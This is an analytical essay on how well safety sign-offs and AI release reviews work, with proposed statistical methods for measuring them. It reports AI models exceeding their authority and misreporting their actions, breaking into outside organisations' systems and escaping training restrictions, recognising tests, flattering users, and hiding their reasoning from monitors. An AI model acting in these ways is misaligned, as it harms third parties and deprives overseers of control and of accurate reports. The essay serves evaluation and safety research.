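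An earlier sign-off also has problems. Stopping a training run halfway may waste much of the money already spent on it, which gives managers a reason to accept a weak argument. Reviewers also have to predict how the model will behave after more training, when it may have abilities that no test has yet revealed.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Those responsible had signed off a safety case for this type of aircraft before the accident.

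*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably touched a very hot air pipe. The safety case should have identified this danger, but the people preparing it widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. When BAE Systems, the manufacturer, handed over its work, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified".

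QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and should have caught this, but Haddon-Cave found that it supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports or otherwise checking the work. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft also failed to check the work properly. With three organisations involved, each could assume that another had looked carefully.

The Nimrod crash is strong evidence that a completed safety case can miss a fatal danger, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Investigators examine a safety case closely after a crash, but they have much less reason to examine one that led engineers to repair a faulty pipe. The inquiry also can't show that the aircraft would have been safer without a safety case, though having one may have given people false confidence.

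Supporters of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's safety case failed because it was badly prepared. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent one would have prevented the accident. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so. Because a safety case makes the argument explicit, outsiders can at least dispute it.

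This reply is partly convincing. Haddon-Cave could identify what the Nimrod team had missed because the danger was an ordinary engineering fault that a careful inspection could have found. But almost any failed procedure would have worked if everyone had carried it out well. To decide whether to require safety cases, we need to know how well companies will write and check them under ordinary commercial pressure. Ontario's surgical checklist had much less effect than the version in the original study, perhaps because hospitals carried it out less well in routine use.

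AI models are also harder to inspect than aircraft, because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Anthropic's August report lists this possibility among its limitations. Reviewers who avoided every mistake in the Nimrod case could therefore still approve an AI safety case based on misleading evidence.

### What expert ratings can show

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from AI. Three stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed that these measures would be effective in each of the four areas of risk studied.

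The survey shows that release reviews and audits have support beyond the companies that use them, and it helps identify which measures researchers should test first. But it collected experts' judgments of what would work, and did not compare reviewed releases with similar unreviewed ones.

A larger survey would not solve this problem. With 76 randomly chosen experts, a result of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Asking 7,600 would reduce that to about 1 point, but the survey would still measure only opinion. If most of the experts had learned from the same few cases, they could all be wrong in the same way. Medical specialists also recommend double-checking drugs, although good evidence that it protects patients is still lacking.

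Ratings of company policies have the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks from advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The summer 2026 edition criticised rules that allow overrides. This criticism is reasonable, since a warning can't prevent harm if the company ignores it. But a company could remove the override and get a better grade even if its reviewers missed dangerous models, or if it appointed reviewers who never object.

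A rating would be evidence about harm if it predicted harm. Researchers could check whether highly rated developers later had fewer serious incidents than poorly rated ones with similar models and numbers of users. Even if they did, those developers might be more careful in other ways, a problem that also affects the study of police agencies that require reports when officers point a gun.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that evidence about how well safeguards work in practice is still limited. These procedures are mostly unproven, in the sense used at the beginning.

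### Approval of ordinary software changes

Companies required approval for software changes long before they reviewed advanced AI models. At some companies, an engineer who wants to change a live system must get permission from a manager or a change advisory board, a committee that usually does not include the people who wrote the code. This approval is also a sign-off before a risky operation, because the change can cause an outage or a security problem.

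The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. Its 2019 report found that organisations requiring outside approval for changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that a more formal approval process was linked to fewer failed changes. DORA recommended having colleagues review changes during development, supported by automated tests.

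The figure of 2.6 is based on DORA's performance score, which included how often teams released changes and how long each one took. Waiting for a committee worsens both, so an approval process could lower a team's score without making its software less safe. The result for failed changes is more relevant because it is closer to an outcome measure.

That result has weaknesses too. Respondents reported their own failure rates instead of supplying records, and they chose from broad bands, the lowest being 0 to 15 per cent. A team that cut its failures from 14 per cent to 2 would have stayed in the same band. Organisations with fragile systems may also be more likely to introduce strict approval after an outage, which would make approval look less useful than it is.

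The surveys therefore give reason to doubt that a distant committee makes routine changes safer, but they can't rule out a benefit. They are even weaker evidence about AI releases, because these are much rarer than software updates and can be harder to reverse. A company can often undo a faulty update within minutes, but it can't recall a model once outsiders have downloaded it.

A software company could get better evidence by randomly sending some low-risk changes to a committee for review and others to a colleague, then using its server records to compare how many caused failures. Few organisations seem to have published such a trial, although many make enough changes in a year to run one.

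## What AI release reviews stopped, let through and never saw

There has been no trial of release reviews, so outsiders have to rely on individual cases. Developers have sometimes stopped a model or limited who could use it. They have also released models despite their testers' doubts, or before the review or its paperwork was complete. In 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers during testing, before a release review could have stopped them.

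### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with little human help. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking first, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. The model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* does not identify.

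According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off: the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But a model that keeps trying may also be more likely to ignore a limit that blocks it. The fault may therefore have been a side effect of something customers wanted.

Rai and Mint attribute the decision to the company without naming the person or group that made it. It is unclear from their accounts whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or whether anyone senior argued for going ahead. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

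The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's review can bind the company. It came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, during a close race with Anthropic. If the review existed only for show, OpenAI probably would not have cancelled a product then.

This case is weaker evidence about what the review would do in a quieter year. OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems that summer, and days earlier the company had paused the training of its most capable models. Managers therefore had their own reasons to avoid another scandal, and might have held back a doubtful model even if the review had been weak.

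### How much harm did the cancellation prevent?

The cancellation doesn't show how much harm it prevented. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare GPT-6.1 Astra with what people used instead, mostly the existing GPT-6 Astra or a competitor's model.

Suppose that GPT-6.1 would have exceeded its authority in three of every 10,000 tasks, that GPT-6 did so in two, and that users ran 100 million tasks during the seven weeks. The cancellation would then have prevented 10,000 unauthorised acts. Most might be trivial, such as editing a file the user hadn't mentioned. If one in 1,000 did real damage, the cancellation would have prevented ten damaging incidents. These figures are invented, but OpenAI could supply some of the real ones, since it tested both models. It would be harder to find out how often an unauthorised act does damage in ordinary use.

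The calculation also assumes that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was safer. OpenAI could help readers check this by publishing GPT-6.2's results on the two evaluations where GPT-6.1 had done worse. If GPT-6.2 did no better, the review may have delayed the harm by seven weeks without removing its cause.

If employees went on using GPT-6.1 inside the company, any harm it did there would have to be subtracted from the benefit.

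### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model in the series. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

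OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with a limited set of organisations. It had already rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company therefore let only a small group of trusted testers use the strongest cyber features, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

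Limits like these let a company sell a model for ordinary work while withholding its most dangerous abilities from most customers. They are possible because the model runs on computers the company controls. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed a downloadable model to allow more time for safety tests. Sam Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's restrictions. OpenAI released the model the following month.

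Restricting who can use a dangerous feature mainly guards against people who would misuse it, and may do less to stop a model that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest user. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulations, the model carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra carried on even after it was explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds.

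AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The results therefore cannot show how often the released version would do the same. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or the model's own misalignment. Repeating AISI's tests with those protections switched on would show how much they help, and would come much closer to measuring the review's benefit than listing the conditions it imposed.

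### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used in ChatGPT, even though the company's testers had doubts about it. The update turned out to be sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff reviewed the update. Automated tests measured its performance in mathematics, programming and conversation, and safety tests checked mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help from it. Experienced employees talked to it at length, a step they called "vibe checks". A small number of ordinary users then tried it, so staff could compare their reactions with those to the existing version.

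The automated tests generally looked good and users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the release process had no specific test for it.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear the model was not behaving as the company wanted. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

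OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence, but didn't estimate how many people the update harmed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if the update harmed even one in a million of them, it harmed 500 people.

### Why the favourable results were misleading

One change in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this may have weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. But the trial with ordinary users also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. It therefore resembled a primed double check, in that a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to do well.

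The expert testers were a more independent check, but they noticed something wrong without identifying the danger. A test for sycophancy would have made the danger easier to recognise, raising s, the detection rate in the formula for a sign-off's net effect. A rule that testers' doubts could block a release would have made the company more likely to act on those doubts, raising a, the share of detections that someone acts on.

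How seriously OpenAI should have taken its testers' doubts depends on how often they raised them. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If testers thought every one felt slightly off, their doubts were weak evidence of a problem with this one, and acting on them would have meant blocking every update. OpenAI should have taken the doubts much more seriously if testers had raised them only once. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that later caused no trouble.

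OpenAI could have testers write down their doubts before each launch, then compare them with the problems that appear later. This would show how well those doubts predict problems and whether some testers are better judges than others.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates.

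The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that OpenAI acted on this promise. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they did not usually block a launch. In September 2026, it gave deceptive behaviour as one of its reasons for cancelling the Astra release. Much else had changed by then, including the models' abilities and the amount of public attention, so the new rule may not have been the main cause.

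The GPT-4o case also shows why it helps to be able to reverse a release. Monitoring after launch revealed within days what the review had missed, and the company could restore the old version. That would not have helped with harm that takes months to appear.

### Reviews that came late or not at all

In June 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the source. Microsoft first disputed the report, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The board approved them later.

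An approval given after a test has started cannot protect people who have already taken part. The public learned about the 2022 test more than a year later, and only because a former employee spoke to a journalist. A researcher counting the board's approvals would have found one for this test, and would have needed the dates to see that it came after the test had started.

In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public several weeks before it published the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google said that it had already tested the model for safety. If so, the review may have taken place on time, but outsiders could not check its results during those weeks.

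Both cases are process failures, and they show that a company with a formal procedure can go ahead without completing it. Neither shows that anyone was harmed or that the missing steps would have been useless.

### Harm before release

In 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

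| Developer | Date of disclosure | Whose systems the models entered | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI announced its role |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations it did not name | Staff reviewed records of 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | One other company | Meta disclosed it, and said that it happened during testing by an outside firm |
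| Google | 18 September | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed it after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal* |

A perfect release review would not have prevented break-ins that happened while staff were still testing a model. If 40 per cent of the harm from a company's models happened before release, a review that caught every dangerous model could reduce the total by at most 60 per cent. Nobody outside these companies knows the real share, but the 2026 cases show that some harm does happen before release.

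The reviews may have caused some of this harm. Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies during tests of their cyber abilities, and developers rely on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Any fair estimate of the effect of release reviews has to count this harm. Developers still have reason to test, because without the tests they would know less about the models they release, and the same models might do more damage later. But the tests are also risky and need their own precautions.

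The cases also show how easily a developer can overlook harm. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI publicly linked it to OpenAI's models. Anthropic found its three cases in records of 141,000 runs. If each break-in happened in a single run, that is one run in 47,000, and an employee who read a few hundred records would probably have found none of them.

It can even be hard to tell whose model was responsible for an incident. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in September that AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of actions with software tools) had tried to break into a Canadian government website. The agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents in other incidents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

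### OpenAI moves its reviews earlier

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise the standard of behaviour required of its models. It kept certain larger training runs on hold for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outpacing its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

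OpenAI also added a sign-off before internal use. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process", under which staff may not use a model until it passes tests of whether it behaves as intended.

On 20 September, however, another OpenAI model got round its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Approval before internal use could not prevent this, because the model had not reached that stage. Monitoring did alert staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, as Mint reported. OpenAI then paused its most capable models' training, testing and use of software tools until it had added more precautions.

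OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had first cut its training systems off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The exercise resembled a seeded-fault test, but OpenAI had not planted the flaws, so it could not count the ones the agents missed or calculate a detection rate.

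METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported in October that an outside pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but the two organisations had not verified this.

Over about four months, OpenAI extended its checks from public release to internal use and then to training, where it introduced the safety cases described in the previous section. Each change was a reasonable response to harm that earlier checks could not have stopped. Several of the precautions were engineering controls rather than approvals, so if OpenAI's models now cause fewer incidents, it will be hard to tell how much the new sign-offs contributed.

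### Anthropic delays its next models

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic still insisted that its precautions were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, Axios reported. By the end of November, it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced), according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

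Anthropic said it would use the delay to move technical staff to safety and security work and to better protect its models against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The wait gives staff a chance to find problems while the model has less influence, but it will help only if they use the time to look for them.

Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the training delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay is therefore closer to the deterrent effect of a sign-off, and is not an example of a review finding a dangerous model.

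Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each week of delay matters more. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

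The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to punish it, though the price may have risen for other reasons. If a developer can delay a model without losing its investors' support, the commercial pressure to approve doubtful models may be weaker than executives fear. One day's trading is very little evidence for that, and a longer delay that let a competitor take customers would be a better test.

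### Did the pauses make the models safer?

A pause prevents the harm that the suspended work would have done during that time, but it has a lasting effect only if staff resume with better precautions. A company could measure the lasting effect by comparing the number of unauthorised actions models took per 1,000 runs before and after the pause.

The comparison would be difficult because the companies improved their monitoring at the same time. Suppose that models misbehaved in 20 of every 1,000 runs before a pause and staff noticed a quarter of those cases, so they recorded five. If the pause halved the misbehaviour but better monitoring caught every case, they would record ten, twice as many as before. Official torture figures can mislead in the same way.

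A company that kept its old records could avoid this problem by searching them with its new monitoring too. Anthropic's review of 141,000 earlier runs shows this is possible. A fall in the rate would then be much better evidence, because the same method would cover both periods.

### Why the known cases cannot give a success rate

The public sees only a small and unusual selection of what release reviews do. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents, but far fewer cases have received much public attention. Some of the others may have been trivial, but nobody can tell from the famous cases what a typical one was like.

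Different kinds of cases also become public for different reasons. A company may announce that it has cancelled a dangerous model because this makes it look responsible. It has less reason to disclose that a manager ignored a warning or that staff skipped a review, so the public may learn of these cases only from a former employee or a journalist. When reviewers get a small team to fix a problem early, there may be no event to report. The public record could make reviews look either better or worse than they are.

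The number of reviews is also unknown. Suppose outsiders know of one dangerous model that a company stopped and one that it released. If there were no others, the reviewers stopped half of the dangerous models. If the company released eight more dangerous models whose harm nobody traced to them, the reviewers stopped only one in ten. Both possibilities fit the same news reports. Outsiders also don't know how many safe models the company delayed or cancelled by mistake.

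Most of the detailed accounts also come from the companies involved. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is fairly believable because the company admits making the wrong decision. But it chose which facts to publish, and outsiders can't check how strongly the testers objected. The embedded evaluators now working at OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to check such accounts in future, if they can see reviews that ended in approval as well as those that became controversial.

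*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relied on more than two dozen sources who thought AI models were becoming powerful faster than people were learning to control them. Their two main worries, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, were that rewarding a model for passing tests during training can teach it to cheat, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning behind explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

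If the employees are right about concealed reasoning, reviewers will find it harder to recognise dangerous models as the models improve, so a good record so far would not guarantee good results later. But people who speak to a reporter about safety are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so two dozen of them can't show what most employees think. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

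Some of the people involved have also discussed keeping future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. A developer that did this could report that it had never released a dangerous model, even if its unreleased models were breaking into other organisations' systems.

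## How to measure a sign-off when serious harm is rare

Suppose an AI company has released 20 models under its release review, and none has caused serious harm. Twenty releases are too few to show that the risk is low, let alone that the review works.

If each release independently carries a risk p of serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

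*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 20 releases, this gives 13.9 per cent, so the company's record is consistent with any risk from zero to about one in seven per release.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut that puts the upper bound at 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. With 20 releases the rule gives 15 per cent, which is slightly too high, but with 300 it gives 1 per cent, which is almost exact. The company would need about 3,000 releases without serious harm to bring the bound down to one in 1,000.

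A count of zero also depends on how carefully people looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was and how long it lasted. An AI model released last week has had little time to cause harm. Even a long, well-checked record doesn't show how much harm would have occurred without the sign-off.

### How many operations a comparison needs

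To estimate the effect of a sign-off, researchers need a second group of operations without it, or with a weaker version. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of operations in each group:

*n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups, and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, and the 0.842 sets the study's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80 per cent.

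If a sign-off cuts the rate of harm from 2 to 1 per cent, m, the average of the two rates, is 0.015. The first term is 1.96 × 0.1719 = 0.3369 and the second is 0.842 × 0.1718 = 0.1446. Their sum is 0.4815. Squaring that and dividing by 0.01² gives about 2,300 releases per group. A company with 20 releases a year, half of them in each group, would need more than 230 years to reach that number.

| Fall in the rate of harm | Operations needed in each group |
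|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | About 200 |
| From 2% to 1% | About 2,300 |
| From 2% to 1.5% | About 10,800 |
| From 0.2% to 0.1% | About 23,500 |

When a study can't reach the required size, Hickey and colleagues suggest pooling cases with other centres or choosing an outcome that happens more often. Pooling alone wouldn't make a study of AI disasters practical, because ten companies with 20 releases each would still need 23 years. A more common outcome is easier to study. If a serious defect turns up in 20 per cent of releases, as in the first row of the table, a study could detect a halving of that share with 400 releases in total.

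### Introducing the sign-off in stages

An organisation with many similar teams can use a staggered rollout, as the two Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist:

1. Choose the outcome measure and start recording it in every team before any of them has the sign-off.
2. Draw lots for the date on which each team will start.
3. Keep recording until the last team has started.
4. Within each month, compare the teams that have the sign-off with those still waiting.

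Better equipment or a quieter year affects both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Using thirty small teams would also avoid a weakness of the Norwegian trial, which randomized only five specialties.

If the sign-off has to start everywhere on the same day, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They record harm every month for a year or two beforehand, extend the trend past the starting date, and compare what happens with that extension. The simplest model is

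*harm in month t = a + b·t + c·S + d·S·(t − T)*

where T is the month when the sign-off starts, and S is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. The existing trend is b, the immediate change is c, and d is the change in the trend.

For example, suppose the monthly number of near misses falls by one each month, from 60 to 36 over two years, and the sign-off then begins. A year later there are 18 a month. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the sign-off prevented 18 near misses a month, but the old trend would have brought the number down to 24 anyway, so the estimated effect is six a month. Data from a place that kept the old rules would help show whether something else changed in the same month.

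### Choosing the depth of review by lot

Random assignment usually gives a clearer answer, and every plan still gets the organisation's usual review. A computer then picks half of the routine plans at random for a fuller review, with more time or an independent tester. The most dangerous plans always get the fuller review.

Analysts should compare the plans by the review the computer assigned, even if some received the other kind. Otherwise the results would be biased whenever a worried manager moved a risky plan to full review. Ideally, teams also won't know which review they will get when they write their plans. Every team then faces the same chance of a full review, so the comparison will leave out any deterrent effect.

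California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, has already run a lottery of this kind. From 1996 to 2006, it randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied 409 inspected single-site firms. They matched each one with an uninspected firm in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in size if there were several, and compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups.

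Compared with the controls, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost fell by 26 per cent. The published confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to ordinary percentages, they are about 2 to 16 per cent for the fall in injuries and about 8 to 40 per cent for the fall in costs. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years. The inspections did not seem to drive firms out of business, since 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, against 5.6 per cent of the controls.

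Levine told Congress that the design was a "gold standard" trial, but the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence only "moderate". Cal/OSHA had selected firms at random, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw and not been selected, so they had to find their own controls. Inspectors also had some choice about which of the selected firms to visit. The department's rating seems fairer, although the inspected firms and the controls had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections.

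The same researchers later studied a federal programme where they could identify the workplaces not picked in the lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, describes 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those selected had 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept people off work, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

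*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each federal workplace inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. That figure probably understates an inspection's effect, because inspectors visited only about 80 per cent of the selected workplaces and, within three years, had also visited 24 per cent of the others. A trial of release reviews would have the same problem if staff kept sending models assigned to light review for a full one.

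Together, these studies make it likely that inspections reduce injuries modestly. A factory can open without waiting for an inspection, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to sign-offs. The same study design could still be used for sign-offs, with two cautions. Levine points out that comparing inspected and uninspected firms misses any effect the threat of inspection has on all of them. Random selection may also waste reviewers' knowledge of where the danger is. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) estimated from an experiment with pollution inspections in India that the inspections regulators chose themselves cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

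### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Where a review applies only above a certain level of risk, researchers can compare cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. In one cycle of the federal inspection programme, the main list included workplaces that had more than 15 injuries leading to time off, lighter duties or a transfer per 100 full-time workers. A factory with a rate of 15.1 is much like one with a rate of 14.9, but inspectors were more likely to visit the first.

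Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, found that crossing the line raised the chance of an inspection under the programme by 22.7 percentage points. Since many workplaces above the line never had one, the researchers had to scale up the difference in injuries:

*effect of an inspection = difference in injury rate ÷ difference in the share inspected*

They estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.8 injuries per 100 workers, or 20 per cent. This implies that the injury rate dropped by about 0.4 per 100 workers at the line, since 0.4 ÷ 0.227 is roughly 1.8.

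The method fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they are on. Here, employers reported their injuries before the regulator set the cut-off, and there was no sign that employers had bunched just below it. But the estimate applies only to workplaces near the cut-off. The published version of the study, Li and Singleton (2019), found a benefit only in the first year after the inspection cycle, and none for other measures of injury.

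An AI company usually knows its capability thresholds in advance and could stop testing a model that scores just below a threshold. Few models come close to any particular threshold. The method is better suited to routine software changes, if a company gives each change a risk score and sends those above a certain score to a committee.

### Testing whether reviewers notice danger

Researchers can test parts of a sign-off much sooner than they can measure its effect on disasters. If reviewers find 30 of the 40 planted faults in a seeded-fault test, their estimated detection rate is 75 per cent. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, use a formula called the Wilson interval for injury rates, and it suits this case too:

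*[q + z²/2n ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

If reviewers find 30 of 40 faults (q = 0.75, n = 40, z = 1.96), the 95 per cent interval for their detection rate runs from 60 to 86 per cent. Finding 300 out of 400 would narrow it to between 71 and 79 per cent. The faults should vary in difficulty, because reviewers may find every missing signature and overlook every misleading test result. The test also needs some files without faults, to count how often reviewers wrongly refuse to sign off.

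The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress, has tested a real sign-off in this way. American researchers often need an ethics board's approval before experimenting on people. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that GAO investigators had created fictitious companies to test these boards. According to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*, the investigators sent three boards a proposed study of an invented medical device with "no proven test history and bogus specifications", and one board approved it.

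The test showed that a board could approve a study of a device that did not exist. Three decisions are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. Two of them were correct, which gives an interval of 21 to 94 per cent for the rate of correct decisions.

### Learning from ordinary reviews

A company can also give the same real file to two panels that don't know each other's conclusions. If they reach different decisions, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two panels that each approved 95 per cent of files at random would still agree about 90 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

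Comparing the specific dangers each panel finds is more informative. Suppose one panel finds 12, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second panel found half of what the first found. If it found half of all the dangers, there were 20 in total (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the panels found 16, so they probably missed about four. This estimate is too low if both panels tend to overlook the same dangers.

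A log of changes shows what the review added. Before the review, the team writes down any changes it already intends to make. Afterwards, someone records what the reviewers changed and why. An outside expert then judges which of the two versions of the plan is more dangerous, without knowing which came first. A review that produces many changes but no safer plans is probably unnecessary work.

Reviewers can also write down how likely they think particular problems are, so that others can compare these predictions with later events. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and the result, counted as 1 if the problem happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose one release in ten causes a problem. A reviewer who gave every release a 10 per cent chance would score 0.09, while one who gave 60 per cent to the release that caused the problem and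 10 per cent to the others would score 0.025. Nobody can score predictions about plans that the reviewers refused.

### When a substitute tracks harm

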